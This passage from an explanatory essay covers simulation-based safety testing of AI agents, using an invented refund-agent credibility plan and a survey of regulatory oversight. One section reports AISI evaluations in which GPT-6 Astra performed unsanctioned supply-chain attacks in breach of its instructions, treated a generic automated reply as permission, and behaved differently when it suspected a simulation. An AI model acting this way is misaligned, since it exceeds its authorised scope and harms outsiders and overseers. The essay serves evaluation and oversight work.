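The most convincing answer is to use simulation to look for ways an agent is unsafe, rather than to show that it is safe. A single realistic failure proves that a fault exists, so the simulator doesn't need to cover all of real use or get the frequencies right. The developer can confirm a suspected fault by reading the record or repeating the case under supervision. If the failure turns out to be an artefact of the simulator, the developer has wasted some time.

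This also changes how testers should choose their scenarios. They need a random sample of ordinary use to estimate a failure rate, but should concentrate on strange and difficult cases to find faults. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues can help find faults, since the researchers also used them to decide how much computing to give each of several models that search for harmful requests.

The results are hard to interpret once the search stops finding new faults. The failure rate among deliberately difficult cases can't be used as the failure rate in real use, and a company will be tempted to present a long, fruitless search as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but how much depends on how well the search can find faults that exist.

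Testers can measure that ability by planting known faults. The researchers did this in the certification pilot, and the proposed method missed most of the planted faults in the main experiment. But planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Comparing two independent searches is another way to estimate how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and then counting how many in a second catch are marked.

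The estimate fails if both teams miss the same kinds of fault, as the two simulators in the smart-home study did. Two simulators that leave out the same part of reality will expose many of the same faults, and this large overlap will make the number of undiscovered faults look small. A search with simulated users and tools should therefore be paired with at least one that doesn't use them, such as a review of complaints and supervised real cases. The developer can also use any fault found only there to identify what the simulator is missing.

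## What would a credibility plan for an AI agent look like?

A credibility plan states, before any tests, what a simulation will help decide and how good the evidence has to be. The example here roughly follows ICH's assessment table for drugs, but applies it to an AI agent that handles refunds for an online shop. The shop, the agent and every number in the plan are invented.

The agent is a language model that chats with customers. It can look up an order, ask for proof of identity, and pay or refuse a refund under the shop's returns policy. The shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day, 880 for $50 or less and 120 for more than $50 and up to $5,000. The simulator consists of a simulated customer and mock versions of the order database and the payment system.

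The managers are considering two uses. In the first, the agent pays refunds of up to $50, and staff review the day's payments before any money leaves the shop. In the second, it pays refunds of up to $5,000 immediately and nobody reviews them. In both cases the payment software enforces the cap.

### Where the limits come from

The failure that worries the shop most is a wrong payment, meaning a refund that its policy doesn't allow. It decides that it can afford to lose at most $1,000 a day this way. Let *r* be the share of requests that the agent wrongly pays, and assume the worst case, in which every wrong payment is for the highest amount possible. For refunds up to $50, the daily loss before staff review is

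880 × *r* × $50 = $44,000 × *r*

This reaches $1,000 when *r* is about 2.3%. For refunds up to $5,000, the loss is

(880 × *r* × $50) + (120 × *r* × $5,000) = $644,000 × *r*

which reaches $1,000 when *r* is about 0.16%. The shop rounds down and sets limits of 2% and 0.1%. The second limit is 20 times stricter, although the agent and the simulator are the same. Both limits come from the harm that a mistake would do, unlike the 95% pass mark in the certification scheme for enterprise agents, which had no link to real incidents.

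These sums are right only if wrong payments are isolated events. But a customer who finds a phrase that fools the agent can post it online, and 200 people might use it the same afternoon. At $50 each, that would cost at most $10,000, and staff could cancel the payments at the end of the day, but at $5,000 each, it would cost $1 million before anyone noticed. The shop therefore rates the consequence of a wrong decision as minor for the first use and severe for the second.

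An agent that refused every refund would never make a wrong payment, so the full plan also needs a question about wrongful refusals, with its own limits.

### The plan

The comparator is a supervised trial. The agent talks to real customers about 500 randomly chosen requests, and a staff member approves or cancels each payment before it goes out. The shop then recreates each case in the simulator, giving the simulated customer the same order and aim, and compares the results in pairs, as in the robot trials described earlier.

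| | Up to $50, daily review | Up to $5,000, no review |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Will the agent wrongly pay fewer than 2% of these requests? | Will the agent wrongly pay fewer than 0.1% of these requests? |
| Context of use | The simulation helps decide whether to try the agent on real customers under supervision | The simulation supplies most of the evidence for unsupervised release |
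| Model influence | Low: the trial and the daily review carry most of the weight | High: the trial includes few large refunds, and nobody checks payments after release |
| Decision consequence | Minor | Severe |
| Model risk | Low | High |
| Comparator | The 440 real conversations about refunds up to $50 | All 500 real conversations, including 60 about larger refunds |

Under the FDA's procedure, the shop would have to explain before the trial why the planned evidence would be enough. It couldn't do that for the larger refunds, because even 500 real conversations without a mistake would show only that the rate was probably below 0.6%, six times the limit. A reviewer could have rejected this half of the plan before the shop spent anything on it.

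### One set of results, two decisions

Suppose the shop goes ahead anyway. It runs 20,000 simulated conversations with the same mix of requests as last year, and then runs the supervised trial. To see how many wrong payments staff catch, it also hides 50 among the payments they review. The percentages for real conversations are upper limits at 95% confidence.

| Test | Up to $50, daily review | Up to $5,000, no review |
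|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments in simulation | 0.05%, limit 2%: **pass** | 0.05%, limit 0.1%: **pass** |
| Wrong payments in all relevant real conversations | 2 in 440, so below 1.4%, limit 2%: **pass** | 2 in 500, so below 1.3%, limit 0.1%: **fail** |
| Wrong payments in real conversations about large refunds | Not relevant | 0 in 60, so below 5%, limit 0.1%: **fail** |
| Real mistakes that the simulator reproduced | No limit set | 0 of 2, at least 80% required: **fail** |
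| Planted wrong payments that staff caught | 46 of 50, at least 40 required: **pass** | No review |
| Decision | **Accept** | **Refuse**, and offer a narrower use |

The simulation alone would have cleared the agent for both uses. The shop refuses to clear it for large refunds because the evidence is too weak to support the claim that it is fit for them. The real conversations don't show that it is unfit. If its true rate of wrong payments were exactly 0.1%, a trial of 500 would still contain two or more wrong payments about 9% of the time.

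The two mistakes are also evidence about the simulator. In both, a real customer quoted the reference number of an old complaint, and the agent took this as proof that someone had already approved the refund. The simulated customers never did this, so the agent handled both cases correctly in simulation. A simulator that reproduced 80% of real mistakes would miss two in a row only 4% of the time. The shop could still report that simulated and real results agreed in 498 of 500 pairs, or 99.6%, even though the simulator missed both mistakes.

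This is tolerable for refunds up to $50 because the simulation was used only to justify starting a supervised trial, much as the diabetes simulator was. The decision to release is based on the trial and the daily review.

The shop can offer the managers a compromise between the two uses, in which the agent handles refunds of up to $5,000 and a member of staff approves any over $50. These approvals would add 120 real conversations about large refunds to the evidence each day. If the agent made no mistakes, the shop would have the 3,000 conversations it needs after 25 days. One mistake would raise the number needed to about 4,700, which would take 40 days. If the supplier updated the language model on day 20, the shop would have to start counting again or argue that the update makes no difference.

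### Checking the people in the plan

The decision on small refunds depends on staff reading what they approve. Someone who has approved hundreds of correct payments in a row may stop reading, so the plan includes planted mistakes. The shop should repeat that check, because staff who catch 46 out of 50 planted mistakes in the first week may catch fewer by the sixth month.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a way to find such problems early. Evaluators first ask the people an AI system will affect what they need to know about it. In the paper's example, a school is considering a chatbot, and the worry is that teachers and students will defer to it instead of using their own judgement. The evaluators restate that worry as behaviour they can observe, such as how often teachers still review the chatbot's content.

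The framework has six stages, each ending in a document, from a "context brief" to a plan for continuous monitoring. This resembles the medical procedure, except that the question comes from the people affected, not the company. Refund staff would probably have mentioned tired reviewers, and perhaps old complaint numbers, before any engineer thought of them. The cost is considerable, and Schwartz and colleagues concede that many organisations may not be able to run such studies alone. A small shop could get part of the benefit by spending an afternoon with its refund staff.

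### Which medical practices carry over

| Practice | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Unchanged | A test result means little without it. For an agent, it has to include the version, tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Risk-scaled validation | With changes | Influence and consequence still work as ratings, but one fault in an agent can hurt thousands of people on the same day |
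| Advance planning | Unchanged | It costs little, and it stops developers from choosing limits that the agent has already met |
| Comparators | With changes | Supervised real use can supply them, but they apply to one version of the agent and go out of date |
| Uncertainty | With changes | Chance error is easy to calculate. The effects of missing situations, or of the agent noticing the test, are not |
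| Applicability | Not for open-ended use | Physics gives engineers a reason to expect similar errors in similar cases, and no such theory covers everything a user might ask |
| Independent review | Not yet | The method would work, but most agents need nobody's approval before release |
| Monitoring after release | With changes | Software can record every case, but agents, users and attackers change quickly |

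Even the refund agent, which has a narrow job, has a problem with applicability. The 440 conversations about small refunds may not be good evidence about large ones, even though the returns policy is the same and the agent reads both kinds of request in the same way. The customers may differ, because someone who wants $5,000 has more reason to lie and to prepare the lie carefully. The shop can find out by collecting conversations about large refunds because it knows which difference to worry about, but the developer of a general assistant often doesn't know which differences matter.

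AI developers could do better than medicine at monitoring. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) compares most current AI testing to a clinical trial and argues that it lacks an equivalent to monitoring a drug after its release. Drug companies depend heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects, whereas the shop has a transcript of every conversation. However, mistakes aren't marked in the transcripts, so somebody has to check a random sample.

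Suppose staff check 100 conversations a week and suspend the agent if they find three or more wrong payments. If the true rate is 0.4%, as the trial suggests, they would suspend the agent needlessly in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, they would suspend it in about 88% of weeks. This check would be good enough for refunds up to $50. For a limit of 0.1%, the shop would have to check thousands of conversations instead of 100.

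### A figure without a context of use

AI test results often reach the public without the statement of use that the medical procedure requires. Schwartz and Waters give the example of a model's "11% hallucination rate", a figure that rarely comes with an explanation of "11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions".

AISI recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that 29.2% of the model's runs included a completed supply chain attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 completed none. In a supply chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. The 29.2% is a rate across AISI's test runs, but a reader who saw only that figure might conclude that GPT-6 Astra attacks somebody in nearly a third of its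 tasks.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests under much more specific conditions. The researchers placed the model in simulated hacking exercises, with instructions listing the networks it was allowed to attack. Its earlier attempts had supposedly failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another language model imitated the tools and the outside world. The researchers had a model write the scenarios, with guidance on what was likely to elicit unsanctioned attacks. They also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity.

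The 29.2% therefore measures how often GPT-6 Astra, without those safeguards, goes as far as trying to plant malicious code in an outsider's software when AISI puts it into simulated hacking exercises designed to tempt it. It doesn't measure how often the model will attack outsiders in ordinary use, or how often an attack would get past OpenAI's safeguards.

Small changes to the conditions produced very different figures.

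| Result for GPT-6 Astra | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 29.2% of runs | Attempts to deliver malicious code across AISI's scenarios |
| 26 of 50 runs | The same, in the ten scenarios that had most often brought out the behaviour in early tests |
| 4 of 49 runs | The same ten scenarios, after the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope |
| 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks | Misbehaviour of various kinds in OpenAI's simulation of coding work |

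Adding one sentence cut the rate from 52% to about 8%. This is probably the study's most useful finding for a company that runs hacking exercises, because it suggests an easy precaution and shows that it isn't enough.

The last row comes from OpenAI's own testing. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 serious flags in the same simulation, about twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's test, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was more than four times as likely to attack as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave better in routine work and worse when it is stuck on a hard problem and has a forbidden way around it. A buyer who had only one of the figures could easily choose the wrong model for the job. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed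 failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The 29.2% could also be either too low or too high. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to set up a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. But the model often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues think simulation awareness may have driven some of the behaviour, but they consider the behaviour worrying either way because the model was breaking its instructions.

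There is almost no real-world data to serve as a comparator. AISI modelled the scenarios on recent incidents, including its own in July 2026, which arose when it tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. Those runs mixed different models and tasks, so they can't show whether 29.2% is too high or too low for GPT-6 Astra.

If the shop were thinking of building its refund agent on GPT-6 Astra, it couldn't use these figures to estimate how often the agent would make wrong payments, but it could use the study to find a scenario to test. In the ten most provocative scenarios, the model asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs and always received the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A refund agent might likewise treat an out-of-office message from a supervisor's inbox as approval, and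 the shop can check this in an afternoon.

AISI gave a fuller account of the limits when it published another result on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI said that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security staff were watching the network, and that the network had none of the cloud services most organisations use. It also disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre added that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. These details let a company compare the simulated network with its own and judge how far the result applies.

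### Who could refuse the evidence?

In the refund plan, the decision on large refunds was "refuse" only because the shop kept to its own limits. By contrast, a medical company whose product needs FDA clearance or approval can't sell it until the company has satisfied the agency. The company must show that the evidence is good enough, so the reviewers don't have to prove that the product is dangerous.

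The European Commission has the strongest comparable powers over AI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from providers of *general-purpose models*, which can be used for many tasks, and to evaluate the models itself. It can also order corrective steps and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the office can restrict a model's access to the market and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

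The AI Office used these powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information in late August, some of which covered safety, monitoring and independent outside evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the office may then evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

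These powers differ from the FDA's in that a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so weak simulated tests don't by themselves hold up the release. The Commission has to notice the weakness, ask for the evidence and build a case, and its capacity to do so is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36, although *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will support enforcement.

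It is also unclear how firmly the office will act. A Commission official said it intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Campaigners wanted it to use its powers early, arguing that the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

Even vigorous enforcement would hardly affect the refund agent. If the shop built the agent on another company's model, a national authority would be responsible for it, not the AI Office. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway. The shop already has to tell customers they are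 talking to an AI system, but it doesn't need anyone to approve its evidence that the agent pays the right people.

| Who might review the evidence | What they can see | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, for devices that need its clearance or approval | What the company must submit, and more on request | Yes |
| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Documents it demands and its own evaluations | It can restrict a model, but release needs no prior approval |
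| Auditor required by a state law | What the law entitles the auditor to see | Only if the law makes release depend on the audit |
| Outside evaluator embedded in an AI company | What the company agrees to show | Only if the company has agreed to be bound |
| AISI | What companies share voluntarily | No |

Audit laws and embedded evaluators mainly improve access. An auditor can point out that a developer chose its limits after seeing the results, and an evaluator working inside the company may notice that the simulated tools differ from the real ones. Both are valuable, because self-reported claims were a weakness of the driving simulators too. But unless the release depends on the auditor's verdict, the company can publish the auditor's criticism and release the product on the same day.

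AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that an outside tester can examine a model closely and publish an unfavourable result without having authority over its release. AISI tested the model before release, with the safeguards off and with full access to the model's written reasoning, which few outsiders get. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so it could not have delayed the release whatever it found. A company that expects bad publicity from such tests could also refuse to take part next time, a choice that a device maker doesn't have with the FDA.

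For an ordinary business agent, a refusal may be most likely to come through a contract. The shop's insurer could decline to cover unreviewed refunds over $50 until it has seen 3,000 supervised conversations without a mistake. The insurer would have reason to read the plan closely because its own money would be at stake. However, it would be concerned only with the shop's losses, and it would lose no money if the agent wrongly denied refunds to honest customers.
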